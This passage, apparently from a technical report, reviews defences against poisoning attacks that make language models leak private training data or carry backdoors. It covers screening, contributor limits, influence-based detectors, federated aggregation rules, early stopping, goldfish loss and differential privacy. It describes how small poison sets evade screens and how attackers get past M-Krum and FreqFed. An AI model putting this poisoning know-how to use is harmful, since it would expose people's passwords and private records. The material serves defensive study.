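Screening only for suspicious material that makes up a noticeable share of the data can miss poison, because a small number of documents can be enough even in a large dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this with backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a prompt contains a particular phrase. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents made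 the model produce gibberish in response to the phrase, while 100 did not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, the attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

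There is less evidence of this kind for privacy poisoning. The 100 records planted by Furukawa and Oprea stayed about as effective on Qwen2.5-7B when the fine-tuning data grew fourfold. The same happened on Llama-3.1-8B with AceReason, where extraction stayed between 5.96 and 6.34 per cent while the share of poison fell from about 4 per cent to 1 per cent. By comparison, the fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues covered a hundredfold increase in data.

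The pattern may not hold for every attack. Draganov and colleagues found that success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. In their tests, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The attack by Al Mamun and colleagues could behave similarly, because in their derivation the poison's strength is proportional to its ratio to clean data. They varied the number of poisoned examples per secret but did not report varying the amount of clean data separately.

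If the number of poisoned records stays constant, screening gets harder as a dataset grows. Suppose CVDD kept the same recall and wrongly flagged the same 1.3 per cent of honest records in a dataset with 100,000 honest records and 100 poisoned ones. It would still catch 39 poisoned records but would also flag about 1,300 honest ones, so a reviewer would have to read about 34 flagged records to find each poisoned one. Flagging only 0.1 per cent of the data would reduce the reviewer's work but would probably miss more of the poison.

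A company should ask how many records one attacker could add, and test its screen on a full-size dataset containing that many poisoned records. A rule that raises an alarm only when 1 per cent of the data looks suspicious would not be triggered by 100 poisoned records in 100,000, even if the screen recognised every one of them.

### Limiting and tracing contributors

A limit on records per contributor can help even if the company cannot recognise poison. How much it helps depends on how many records the attack needs and how easily the attacker can open more accounts.

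A limit of 50 records per account would make the attack by Al Mamun and colleagues much weaker, since it worked best with 100 planted examples for a single secret and barely worked with 50. An attacker with two accounts could get around the limit, however. The limit would not stop the reply-suggestion attack, which needed only five exchanges, and a limit low enough to stop it would discard most of what ordinary users write.

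Limits on how much each account can contribute work better when accounts are hard or expensive to create, for example because the company checks identities or admits only paying customers. They are of little use for text from the open web, where one person can publish on many sites and the company often does not know who wrote a page.

Provenance records show who supplied each item, when and through which channel. A company can use them to examine each contributor's submissions together, which can make a weak screen much more useful. If an attacker submits 100 poisoned records from one account, a screen with CVDD's rates would flag about 39 of them, compared with about one of an honest contributor's 100 records. The company could then remove everything from the attacker's account, including the about 61 poisoned records that the screen missed.

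Grouping records by account helps less as the attacker spreads the poison over more accounts, and it does not help at all when each account holds one record. If every account in the dataset held five records, the attacker would need 20 accounts. A company that removed any account with at least two flagged records would remove about 13 of those 20 and only about two of the 1,008 honest ones. That would leave 35 poisoned records, compared with 61 if the company removed only the flagged records.

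These figures depend on the screen making its errors independently. In practice, an honest person with an unusual writing style might have many records flagged, and the company would have to review such accounts before deleting them. The attacker could also hide the poison among a larger number of honest contributions.

Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with audits of the dataset and the trained model, but do not measure how much provenance would help. Neither Furukawa and Oprea nor Al Mamun and colleagues test contributor limits or provenance against their attacks. Testing these defences would be fairly simple, because the experimenter could assign existing records to accounts and vary how many accounts the attacker controls.

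### Detectors that use the model's training signals

A record may look normal but affect the model unusually. Some detectors therefore examine gradients (how training on a record would change the model's parameters) or activations (the model's internal values as it processes text).

*GradSentry* (2026) calculates a separate gradient for each record, which can take a lot of memory, and measures how evenly the gradient's strength is spread across directions. In its tests, the spread was more even for poisoned records than for clean ones. The experiments cover backdoors in fine-tuning data.

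Other methods estimate each record's influence on the trained model. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses influence scores to find examples that make a model write biased summaries. The highest-scoring fifth of the data contained 87 to 89 per cent of the poison, and the highest-scoring tenth contained 71 to 73 per cent. In a dataset of 5,140 records, 100 of them poisoned, the top fifth would include more than 900 honest records, so the method applies a second filter based on meaning.

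Results depend on how a method estimates influence. In one test in *f-INE* (2025), poison made a model more negative about a politician. The new method ranked more than 60 per cent of the planted instructions in the top fifth by influence, compared with 44 per cent for an older method. The researchers calculated influence on test questions about that politician, but a company would not normally know which subject an attacker had chosen. To find poison meant to make a model leak private data, the company might instead plant canaries and look for records that make the model more likely to reveal them.

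Loss alone can be a poor way to find poisoned examples. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) studied poison that makes a model refuse certain requests, and tested removing the training examples with the highest loss. Removing half of 10,000 examples eliminated only 48 per cent of the poison, about what random removal would achieve. Refusals were easy for the model to learn, so the planted examples did not have unusually high loss.

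All four works used poison meant to change a model's behaviour, and none measured whether a detector prevents leakage. The question exchanges that Furukawa and Oprea planted may be hard to tell from clean data by their gradients, because writing a mathematics question is a normal task for a model trained on mathematics. But the attack works only if those exchanges have an unusually large effect on other people's questions, which an influence score might detect.

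### One malicious participant in federated learning

Al Mamun and colleagues first tested their attack on a server that simply averages the participants' parameters. Each of the ten participants held 10,000 examples. One was malicious, and all its examples were decoys for 100 secrets that the others held. Training ran for 80 rounds, with ten local passes over the data in each. The table gives the share of secrets to which the joint model assigned a probability above each threshold.

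| Model | Above 0.10, no attacker | Above 0.10, one attacker | Above 0.50, one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 9% | 99% | 85% |
| GPT-2 Small | 12% | 100% | 93% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 0% | 97% | 92% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0% | 99% | 83% |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 0% | 100% | 97% |

The attacker had only a tenth of the weight in the average. On three models that process both images and text, one attacker raised the extraction rate from 1–9 per cent to 86–100 per cent.

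However, the training schedule strongly favoured memorisation. Each participant went through its data 800 times (80 rounds of ten passes), compared with 20 times in the researchers' centralised experiments. This may explain why GPT-2 Small leaked 12 per cent of secrets at the lower threshold even without an attacker, compared with 3 per cent in centralised training. A shorter schedule might reduce both ordinary leakage and the success of the attack.

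Robust aggregation replaces the plain average of participants' updates with a rule that limits the effect of unusual ones. Related methods try to identify malicious participants and exclude them. Al Mamun and colleagues tested two methods of each kind on GPT-2 Small, again with one attacker among ten participants.

| Rule | How it judges an update | Stopped the attacker? | Rejected honest participants? |
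|---|---|---|---|
| M-Krum | Distance from the most similar other updates | No | Yes |
| FreqFed | Clusters based on low-frequency patterns in the parameters | No | No |
| MESAS | Several statistical tests and six distance measures | Yes | Yes |
| AlignIns | Agreement with the overall direction of the updates | Yes | No |

M-Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances from its nearest neighbours, then averages the m updates with the lowest scores. This works if malicious updates lie far from honest ones, but here the attacker's update was close enough to pass. The researchers set m to seven and then to three, and both times M-Krum accepted the attacker's update and rejected honest ones.

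A stricter setting can therefore increase the attacker's influence. If all participants have equal weight, the attacker contributes a tenth of a plain average of ten updates, but a third if M-Krum keeps only three updates and the attacker's is one of them.

FreqFed also let the attacker through, because the malicious update fell into the same cluster as the honest ones. MESAS caught the attacker in every round but also removed several honest participants, which made the joint model worse. In a network of hospitals, such a rule might repeatedly exclude one whose patients differ from those at the others.

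AlignIns gave the best result, excluding only the attacker. It compares the direction of each participant's parameter update with the overall direction. Al Mamun and colleagues conclude that it completely stops their attack, but they tested it on only one small model and against one attacker who had not adapted to the rule. An adaptive attacker could try to raise the loss on the decoys while keeping the update's direction close to the honest ones. The researchers also do not report extraction rates for any of the four rules, so it is unclear how much leakage remained after MESAS or AlignIns excluded the attacker.

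A server must inspect each participant's update to apply these rules. This conflicts with cryptographic protocols that show the server only the combined update, so an organisation that wants both needs a way to run the checks without exposing individual updates.

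## Training changes that reduce memorisation without a guarantee

If poisoned records pass a company's screens, the company can still change how the model learns from the training data, for example by training for less time or by leaving some tokens out of the loss. These changes reduce ordinary memorisation, and most require few resources. But none of them sets a mathematical limit on leakage, so the only evidence that they work against poisoning comes from experiments, and researchers have run few.

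### Stopping early

A model that keeps training on the same text eventually gets better at predicting that text and worse at predicting anything new. To detect this, trainers set some text aside for validation and measure the model's perplexity on it after each pass through the data:

perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

A perplexity of 43 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a uniform choice among 43 tokens. Early stopping ends training when perplexity on the validation text starts to rise.

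In the reply-suggestion study, GPT-2 reached that point after two passes. Over the next eight passes, its perplexity fell from 42.4 to 23.5 on the training data but rose from 43.4 to 48.3 on the validation data. Stopping after two passes therefore gave Jayaraman and colleagues a better model, which also leaked less. The table shows how many of 100 secrets the attacker recovered from poisoned models with 20 queries to the reply service, when each secret appeared ten times in the data.

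| Secret | After ten passes | After two passes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email name with password | 17.0 | 0.8 | 95% |
| Email name | 21.8 | 3.0 | 86% |
| Password | 37.0 | 22.4 | 39% |

Jayaraman and colleagues do not explain why passwords remained extractable. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that passwords are easier to extract than email names because common passwords break into only a few tokens, so the model has fewer predictions to get right. Pretraining may also have contributed, since GPT-2 had probably seen many of these popular passwords already and needed little fine-tuning to produce them. A pair counts as extracted only if both the email name and the password are correct, which may be why extraction of pairs fell along with extraction of email names.

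Early stopping protected less against an attacker who could choose prompts and see token probabilities. Such an attacker recovered ten email names with one query to the early-stopped model, while one query to the reply service recovered none.

Two passes over ten copies still train the model on a secret 20 times. Early stopping works by reducing this repetition, so it does little against the attack by Panda and colleagues, which makes a model memorise a record after one or two occurrences. Early stopping also did not prevent the theft of training questions. Furukawa and Oprea trained their models for three passes because validation loss reached its lowest point by then, so ordinary early stopping would have accepted the poisoned Qwen2.5-14B that revealed 8.44 per cent of its training questions.

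Stopping fine-tuning when validation performance peaks, as is usual, may be too late to limit memorisation. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 examples. Memorisation rose sharply in the first few passes through the data, often well before validation perplexity or task performance was at its best.

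One proposed defence is to stop training at an early sign of memorisation. After each pass through the data, developers prompt the model with the beginnings of training passages and measure what share of the four-, five- or six-token sequences in the true continuation appear in its output, in any order. Passages that the model later memorised word for word usually scored well above the rest one pass earlier. Stopping when the average score passed 20 per cent reduced memorisation with little loss of performance.

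This rule suits long passages better than passwords. If a model fully memorised 100 secrets among 5,000 examples, the average would rise by at most two percentage points. A three-token password is also shorter than any sequence the score counts. A company worried about short secrets could plant canaries in its data and measure their exposure during training, although nobody seems to have tried this as a stopping rule against poisoning.

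### Limiting the loss of each example

In the *Truth Serum* attack, the planted examples raise the model's loss on the right answer, so training on the real record causes a large update. Loss clipping limits that update by scaling any example's loss that exceeds a chosen limit down to the limit before calculating the update.

If poisoning has led an image classifier to give the correct label a probability of 1 per cent, the loss is 4.6, and limiting the loss to 1 reduces the example's effect on the model to about a fifth. An image that the model labels correctly with 90 per cent confidence has a loss of about 0.1, so the limit does not affect it.

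Tramèr and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which contains only images. The moderate limit described earlier, which weakened their poisoning attack but not ordinary membership inference, was 1. The strict limit, under which poisoning still helped the attack by a factor of up to three, was 0.001. A loss of 0.001 corresponds to 99.9 per cent confidence, so a limit that low restrains almost every example the model can still learn from. This reduced accuracy from 91 to 87 per cent, which meant about 45 per cent more errors.

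The moderate limit failed to stop the attacker who mislabels half the training data. Stricter limits did not solve the problem either, because under them the false labels severely reduced the model's accuracy.

Whether loss clipping would protect secrets in text can only be inferred. A password token with a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of 6.9, so a limit of 1 on each token would cut the token's effect to about a seventh. The limit would do the same to rare names and technical terms that the company wants the model to learn. A limit on the average loss of a record would spare those terms but might also miss the password, because one surprising word barely changes the average of a long email. In federated learning, a malicious participant could leave the limit out of its own training.

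### Training on answers alone

When a company fine-tunes a model on questions and answers, it can calculate the loss only on the answers. The model still receives each question as input, but training never directly rewards it for reproducing the question. A phone number that appears only in a user's question is then less likely to leak.

This change does not protect a phone number in an answer, because the model is still trained to predict it. All the secrets in the reply-suggestion study were in replies, so the change would not have helped there. It would also do little for a chatbot that repeats the user's details in the emails it drafts.

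Poisoning can partly undo the protection for questions as well. In the exchanges that Furukawa and Oprea planted, the answer is itself a question, so the model trains on the planted questions even when the company excludes everyone else's. The table shows the share of honest users' questions that the attacker recovered almost word for word.

| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | Questions and answers, clean | Questions and answers, poisoned | Answers only, clean | Answers only, poisoned |
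|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, OpenMathInstruct | 0.51% | 1.84% | 6.48% | 1.19% | 1.70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenMathInstruct | 0.36% | 2.31% | 2.77% | 0.93% | 1.07% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AceReason | 0.34% | 1.19% | 1.28% | 0.61% | 0.38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AceReason | 0.00% | 1.90% | 6.07% | 0.61% | 0.77% |

Training on answers alone cut extraction from the poisoned models by 61 to 87 per cent. In all four cases, the poisoned model trained this way leaked less than a clean model trained on both questions and answers. For Qwen2.5-7B with AceReason, the extraction rate was close to the model's rate before it was trained on the data.

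Poisoning still raised near-verbatim extraction in three of the four cases, but the increases were small. For Llama-3.1-8B with AceReason, the difference between 0.61 and 0.77 per cent is about eight questions out of 5,000, which another training run might reverse. The evidence is clearer for questions recovered with the same meaning but different wording. Poisoning raised the rate of such recoveries in all four cases, for example from 1.80 to 2.94 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B with OpenMathInstruct and from 1.88 to 2.89 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B with AceReason.

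Answers often restate the questions, which may be one reason that questions still leak under this kind of training. A worked solution may repeat the numbers and conditions of the problem, giving the model enough to reconstruct the problem's meaning. Removing these restatements might reduce the remaining leakage, but it would also change what the model learns to write.

### Training fewer parameters

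Full fine-tuning can change every parameter of a model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, instead learns a correction to some of the model's weight matrices (large tables of parameters). It builds each correction by multiplying two much smaller matrices:

adapted weights = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers. With LoRA at rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many. Companies use LoRA mainly because it is cheaper, but the restriction also seems to reduce memorisation.

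Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found significantly less memorisation with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, while the models still performed well on their tasks. Model size and repeated data did not have their usual effect on memorisation.

*Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues, 2025) reports a test closer to the hospital case. Three participants jointly trained models on medical questions mixed with real clinical notes, 30 per cent of which were repeated ten times. The researchers then prompted the finished models with the beginning of a note to see whether they reproduced the next 50 tokens. LoRA reduced memorisation by a factor of up to ten, with almost no loss of accuracy. The benefit was much larger for Llama 2 7B than for a Mistral model of the same size. LoRA also helped when one organisation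 trained on all the data, but even the lowest memorisation rate in that setting was more than ten times the rate before fine-tuning.

LoRA gave no visible protection against a poisoning attacker. Al Mamun and colleagues used it for all three of their Llama models, which leaked none of the target secrets without poisoning but nearly all of them when the training data was poisoned. They also used LoRA for their models that read both images and text, and poisoning exposed most of the secrets in those too.

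A simple calculation suggests why LoRA's small size does not prevent memorisation. A random nine-digit number contains about 30 bits, so 100 of them contain about 3,000 bits. LoRA's correction to a single large matrix has 131,072 adjustable numbers, which is ample room to store them. LoRA may make a model less likely to memorise a record during ordinary training, but the model can still do so when poisoned data encourages memorisation.

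The experiment does not show how much LoRA helped or hurt under poisoning, because Al Mamun and colleagues had no fully fine-tuned Llama for comparison. They also trained for 20 passes over the data, while Bossy and colleagues trained for five. A fair test would fine-tune the same model with LoRA and in full, each with and without poison, and stop every run at its best validation result.

The number of passes over the training data may matter a good deal. Slack and Al Moubayed tried another way of training fewer parameters, updating only the last layers of Llama 3 8B. When they updated more layers, partial memorisation was lower in the first few passes but higher later. A comparison after two passes could therefore favour a different method from a comparison after eight.

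### Skipping some tokens

*Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the goldfish loss, which leaves a fixed share of tokens, such as one in four, out of the training loss. The model still receives those tokens as context for later ones but is never trained to predict them. If it later starts to reproduce a training passage, it has to guess the excluded tokens, and one wrong guess can make the rest of the output diverge from the original.

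The program must skip the same tokens each time a passage appears, or the model will eventually train on all of them. Hans and colleagues therefore apply a hash function to the 13 tokens before each position, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. If the number falls below a threshold, the program skips the token at that position. A news article that appears on many websites then has nearly the same gaps in every copy.

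In a deliberately extreme test, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 passes. The model memorised 84 of the articles word for word with the ordinary loss, but none with the goldfish loss, which skipped one token in four. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar effect on books in models with up to 8 billion parameters. After 128 exposures to a text, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with the ordinary loss reproduced most of the test passages almost perfectly. Models trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and did about as well as ordinary models on other tasks.

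The method makes training somewhat longer. A model that skips a quarter of the tokens must process 26.7 billion to learn from 20 billion. Hans and colleagues found that models trained on these extra tokens matched ordinary ones in validation loss.

Most of these tests used long passages, on which the method works better. Hans and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts memorised tokens with probability 0.999 and skipped tokens, which it must guess from context, with probability 0.95. If training skips every third token, the chance of reciting 256 tokens falls from 77 to 1 per cent, but the chance of reciting 16 tokens falls only from 98 to 75 per cent.

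A password is shorter still, though its tokens are much harder to guess than ordinary words. If the program skips one token in four, a three-token password has a 42 per cent chance of having none skipped (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), and the model then trains on it as usual. Otherwise, the model lacks at least one token. An attacker who sees only text would probably fail to extract the incomplete password, but one who can query the loss could try different values for the missing tokens.

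Repeating the same text in different contexts makes this worse. In the reply-suggestion study, each copy of a password appeared in a different conversation, so the 13 tokens before it would usually differ and the program would skip different parts of the password each time. With ten copies, the model would train on each token of the password about seven or eight times. Hans and colleagues warn of this weakness when passages are similar but not identical. The method should work more consistently on an automated email that always has the same wording before the password.

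They also tested two stronger attacks, though without poisoning. One searched through 30 continuations at a time for text to which the model gave unusually high probability. The defence still worked when the program skipped one token in three, but the search extracted more text as the program skipped fewer tokens. The other attack was membership inference. With false alarms limited to 0.1 per cent, a test based on loss identified more than 95 per cent of the ordinary model's training passages, but less than 10 per cent when the program skipped one token in three or four. A test that also used how easily each passage could be compressed still identified well over 60 per cent.

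Newer methods adjust the loss in other ways. Slack and Al Moubayed reduced memorisation by up to 40 per cent by adding a term based on the same short token sequences as their stopping rule. Bossy and colleagues found that combining LoRA with the goldfish loss improved privacy further without reducing performance.

Nobody appears to have published a test of any of these loss functions against a poisoning attacker, and there are reasons to doubt that they would stop one. A model that skips a quarter of the tokens still trains on the other three quarters of the planted text, which may be enough to teach it to answer a request with passwords or to memorise a certain kind of record. Skipping might work better against the *Truth Serum* attack, in which the planted text and the real record share an opening, so the first token of the secret would be skipped in both or in neither. If it were skipped,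 neither text would directly train the model to predict it, but in the other three quarters of cases the attack on that token could proceed as before.

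## Differential privacy and its tests against poisoning

Changes such as early stopping or the goldfish loss may reduce leakage, but an attacker who finds a better kind of poison could defeat them. Differential privacy provably limits what anyone can learn about a record from the trained model, even with methods not yet invented. How much this protects a password depends on the privacy settings, how many records contain the password and how easy it is to guess.

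### The definition

Training involves chance, for example in which records end up in each batch, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Differential privacy compares the models that could result from two datasets, one of which has an extra record. In the form given in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible results:

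P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

Suppose D includes a message in which Dana gives her password, D′ is the same data without that message, and S contains every result from which a given attacker would name the password correctly. The attacker's chance of success with Dana's message in the data is at most e^ε times the chance without it, plus δ. e^ε is 2.7 at ε = 1, about 3,000 at ε = 8 and about 8.9 million at ε = 16.

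The δ term allows for rare failures. A program that published one record chosen at random from 100,000 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001, even though it always leaks somebody's record. A company should therefore set δ well below one divided by the number of records.

The limit also applies to whatever an attacker does with the finished model, such as sampling replies, comparing losses or ranking candidates. No calculation on the model can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the training data again.

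Suppose Dana picked her password at random from a list of 10,000, and the company trained with ε = 1 and δ = 5 × 10⁻⁶, the values in the reply-suggestion study. Without her message in the data, an attacker with one guess succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. With it, the chance is at most:

2.718 × 0.0001 + 0.000005 ≈ 0.0003

An attacker with 300 guesses would succeed 3 per cent of the time without her message and at most about 8 per cent with it.

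### One step of DP-SGD

Companies usually train with differential privacy by using DP-SGD, which changes how the model learns from each batch. The program calculates a separate gradient for each record, shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, adds the gradients together and then adds random noise. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, writes the update in a form equivalent to this:

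new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × (sum of clipped gradients + noise)

The table shows a batch of three records for a model with only two parameters. The program clips gradients to a length of 1.

| Record | Gradient | Length | Clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary message | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Dana's message | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Another ordinary message | (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |
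| **Sum** | (3.3, 2.4) | | (0.9, 0.2) |

The program then draws a random number for each parameter from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If it draws −0.7 and 1.1, the noisy sum is (0.2, 1.3). With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters change by −0.02 and −0.13.

Without Dana's message, the clipped sum would have been (0.3, −0.6), which is exactly 1 away from the sum with her message. The result (0.2, 1.3) is only about 2.6 times as likely with her message as without it. If the program had added the same noise without clipping, the result would have been about 2.7 million times as likely with her message, which would have revealed that her message was in the data.

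A real run repeats this step thousands of times, and each step can reveal a little more. A program called a privacy accountant calculates the total ε from δ, the number of steps, the share of the data in each batch and the noise multiplier (the standard deviation of the noise divided by the clipping length). A coding mistake can void the guarantee, so testers also check the guarantee with planted records.

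### Why poison does not weaken the guarantee

The definition also applies to poisoned datasets. If two training sets both contain the attacker's records and everyone else's, but only one contains Dana's message, they differ in one record, so the inequality holds. It holds regardless of the wording or amount of poison, because the definition covers every pair of neighbouring datasets. Tramèr and colleagues make the same point, although they did not test their own attack against DP-SGD.

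Their attack makes a real record cause a larger update. Suppose the poison increases the length of the gradient for Dana's message from 5 to 500. DP-SGD clips either gradient to length 1 and adds the same amount of noise, so the attacker gains nothing from the extra length. Poison can also change the model in earlier steps, before it trains on Dana's message. Ganesh therefore proves a limit on the privacy loss at each step that holds whatever the parameters were beforehand, then combines the limits. The same reasoning covers a base model that its supplier built to leak.

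However, the definition compares Dana's risk with her risk in a poisoned model that never trained on her message. If the poison makes the model list common passwords, an attacker may guess hers from that list whether or not the model trained on her message.

Differential privacy also does not guarantee that a poisoned model will behave well. *Amulet* (2025), which tests how defences against one risk affect others, notes that DP-SGD is not designed to stop poisoning. In its experiment on a model with three billion parameters, training at ε = 1 still suppressed a backdoor when there were few poisoned examples, and lowered accuracy by less than eight percentage points. Clipping and noise limit the influence of every record, including the attacker's, but this protection weakens as the attacker adds more records. Other studies that *Amulet* cites reached conflicting conclusions, including that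 private models can be easier to poison.

The guarantee also depends on the training code and on how the data is prepared. An attacker who can change the code could remove the noise, and Debenedetti and colleagues showed that deduplicating the data before training can break the guarantee.

### Repeated secrets and the protected unit

The calculation for Dana assumed that her password appeared in one record. If it appears in ten, removing one still leaves nine, so the guarantee for a single record says little about the password. A limit for all ten comes from applying the definition ten times and removing one record each time. Each application multiplies the previous limit by e^ε and adds δ, so k records have a combined guarantee of:

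ε for the group = k × ε

δ for the group = δ × (1 + e^ε + e^2ε + … + e^(k−1)ε)

The table applies this to an attacker who has one guess at a password from a list of 10,000, again with ε = 1 and δ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ for each record.

| Records containing the password | Group ε | Group δ | Upper limit on the attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.000005 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.00006 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.0004 | 1.5% |
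| 7 | 7 | 0.003 | 11% |
| 9 | 9 | 0.024 | 83% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.064 | None (the formula gives more than 100%) |

This general formula holds for any private procedure, but it can greatly overstate the risk from DP-SGD. Ganesh gets tighter results by calculating how many of the k records are likely to fall into the same batch. His method also avoids a numerical problem. In one example with 2,000 training steps, a standard library returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more records because the numbers in its calculation became too small to handle.

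A rough calculation suggests how much tighter privacy accounting could help. If the whole training run revealed as much as a single release with Gaussian noise at ε = 1 and δ = 5 × 10⁻⁶, then with ten copies, an attacker with one guess would have at most about a 13 per cent chance of success. With 300 guesses, the chance could still reach about 76 per cent.

A company can also choose a larger protected unit. If the unit is everything one user wrote, the guarantee covers all ten emails in which Dana sent herself the same password, but not her colleagues' replies that quote it, because those belong to other users. Protecting a larger unit usually requires more noise or a larger dataset, so a value of ε means little unless the company also states the unit.

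### The reply-suggestion test

Jayaraman and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the poisoned Reddit conversations with ε = 1 and δ = 5 × 10⁻⁶. The protected unit was one message with its reply, but each secret appeared in up to ten different replies, so the general formula gave no useful limit at ten copies.

The attacks nevertheless recovered almost nothing. With 20 queries to the reply service, the attacker obtained none of the passwords, email names or login credentials that had appeared ten times. The same attack had recovered 37 passwords from the undefended model. An attacker who could choose prompts freely and see token probabilities did no better. In two cases an attack found a single password, which Jayaraman and colleagues attribute to randomness in training. The passwords were so common that an occasional match could also be luck.

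The sample replies suggest one reason. When the attacker sent the planted request for passwords, the private model answered with sentences such as "You're welcome." It had apparently not learned to connect the request with a list of passwords. Five planted exchanges had been enough for the undefended model to learn this link, but clipping and noise limit what a model can learn from five records. The defence may therefore have worked partly by blocking the poison, as well as by keeping the model from memorising the secrets.

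To find out where the protection fails, Jayaraman and colleagues trained another model at ε = 100, with 100 planted exchanges and 100 to 1,000 copies of each secret. When each password appeared 1,000 times, one query to the reply service recovered 8 passwords and 20 queries recovered up to 27. The attacker also found about four email names with 20 queries, but no passphrases or login credentials. The researchers suggest that clipping protected the credentials by limiting the effect of unusual records.

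This second test was extreme. If all 100 passwords appeared 1,000 times each, the researchers inserted 100,000 copies into a dataset with 100,000 replies. They also changed the privacy setting, the amount of poison and the number of copies together, so we cannot tell which change caused the leakage. A company would learn more from tests between the two extremes, for example at ε = 8 with 10 or 50 copies of each password.

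The private model was worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 59.1 on unseen conversations, 36 per cent higher than the early-stopped model's 43.4. Jayaraman and colleagues describe its replies as natural and semantically correct, but its replies were also vague. Asked about the weather, the private model suggested "I don't know" once and "I'm not sure" twice, while the undefended model offered replies such as "Good weather".

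A model that has learned less about everything will also leak less. The researchers could have separated this effect from the benefit of differential privacy by also attacking an ordinary model whose training was stopped early, at a perplexity of 59.1. They trained only one private model for each setting, so the results do not show how much leakage varies between training runs.

### Does ranking candidates by loss defeat DP-SGD?

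Al Mamun and colleagues claim that their loss-based attack still finds a secret when DP-SGD stops the model from writing it. The attack looks for the valley that their poisoning creates in the model's loss around the true number. For each candidate, the attacker also obtains the loss of several slightly altered versions and calculates:

score = (average loss of the altered versions − loss of the candidate) / loss of the candidate

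If a candidate has a loss of 2 and its altered versions average 12.9, the score is 5.45. The attacker ranks the candidates by this score and expects the true secret to come first.

The researchers tested this on GPT-2 Small, with one nine-digit number as the secret and an attacker who could change the loss function during training. They recorded whether the secret ranked first or in the top 5, 50 or 100 candidates. The fourth column shows how many standard deviations the secret's score lay from the average score of the other candidates.

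| Noise multiplier | Reported ε | Validation loss | Distance from the average candidate | Rank of the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 10 | 4.81 | −0.67 | Top 100, not top 50 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 4.01 | −0.59 | Top 100, not top 50 |
| 0.16 | 500 | 3.76 | 0.22 | Top 50, not top 5 |
| 0.01 | Infinite | 3.20 | 1.37 | Top 5, not first |
| 0.001 | Infinite | 1.90 | 2.92 | First |
| 0.0001 | Infinite | 0.71 | 17.62 | First |

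The secret ranked first only where the reported ε was infinite, so there was no meaningful privacy guarantee. At a noise multiplier of 0.0001, one record can change the sum of gradients by 10,000 times the standard deviation of the noise. In theory, any amount of this noise gives a finite ε, but here ε would be about 50 million for a single step that included the whole batch.

At ε = 10, the secret ranked in the top 100 of a candidate pool. The paper does not give the pool's size, but the reported scores limit it. The secret scored 0.67 standard deviations below the average candidate, and in any set of numbers at least 31 per cent lie above that point. Since at most 99 candidates ranked above the secret, the pool contained at most about 320 of the billion possible nine-digit numbers.

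A random member of a pool that small would reach the top 100 at least 31 per cent of the time. The score was also below average, whereas a successful attack should push it well above average. The results at ε = 10 and ε = 100 therefore provide no evidence that the method detected the secret. At ε = 500, the secret's score was only slightly above average.

The short list of candidates in this experiment already contained the right answer. An attacker would also have to produce such a list. Searching all the possible numbers would take more than a billion loss queries, plus several more per candidate for its altered versions.

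Differential privacy limits a record's influence on the shape of the loss around a secret as well as on the model's parameters, because the losses are calculated from the parameters. If two sets of possible models are hard to tell apart, so are their losses. Al Mamun and colleagues mistakenly argue that differential privacy limits only the influence on the parameters. For a random nine-digit number that appears in one protected record, training at ε = 10 would limit an attacker with one guess to a success rate of about 0.002 per cent plus δ, even if the attacker could see every loss. Their paper does not state δ, the protected unit or how many records contained the secret, so nobody can calculate the exact limit for their experiment.

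The results show a danger in using DP-SGD with very little noise. A company might lower the noise until its model performs well and still describe the training as private. At the two lowest noise levels, the poisoned models had nearly the same validation loss as clean ones, but clipping did not stop the attacker from using the models' losses to pick out the secret. When the researchers trained without poison at the same noise levels, the secret never reached the top 100.

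When the poisoned models always chose the most probable next token, they never wrote the secret, even with the least noise. The researchers do not report results for random sampling, which might have revealed the secret.

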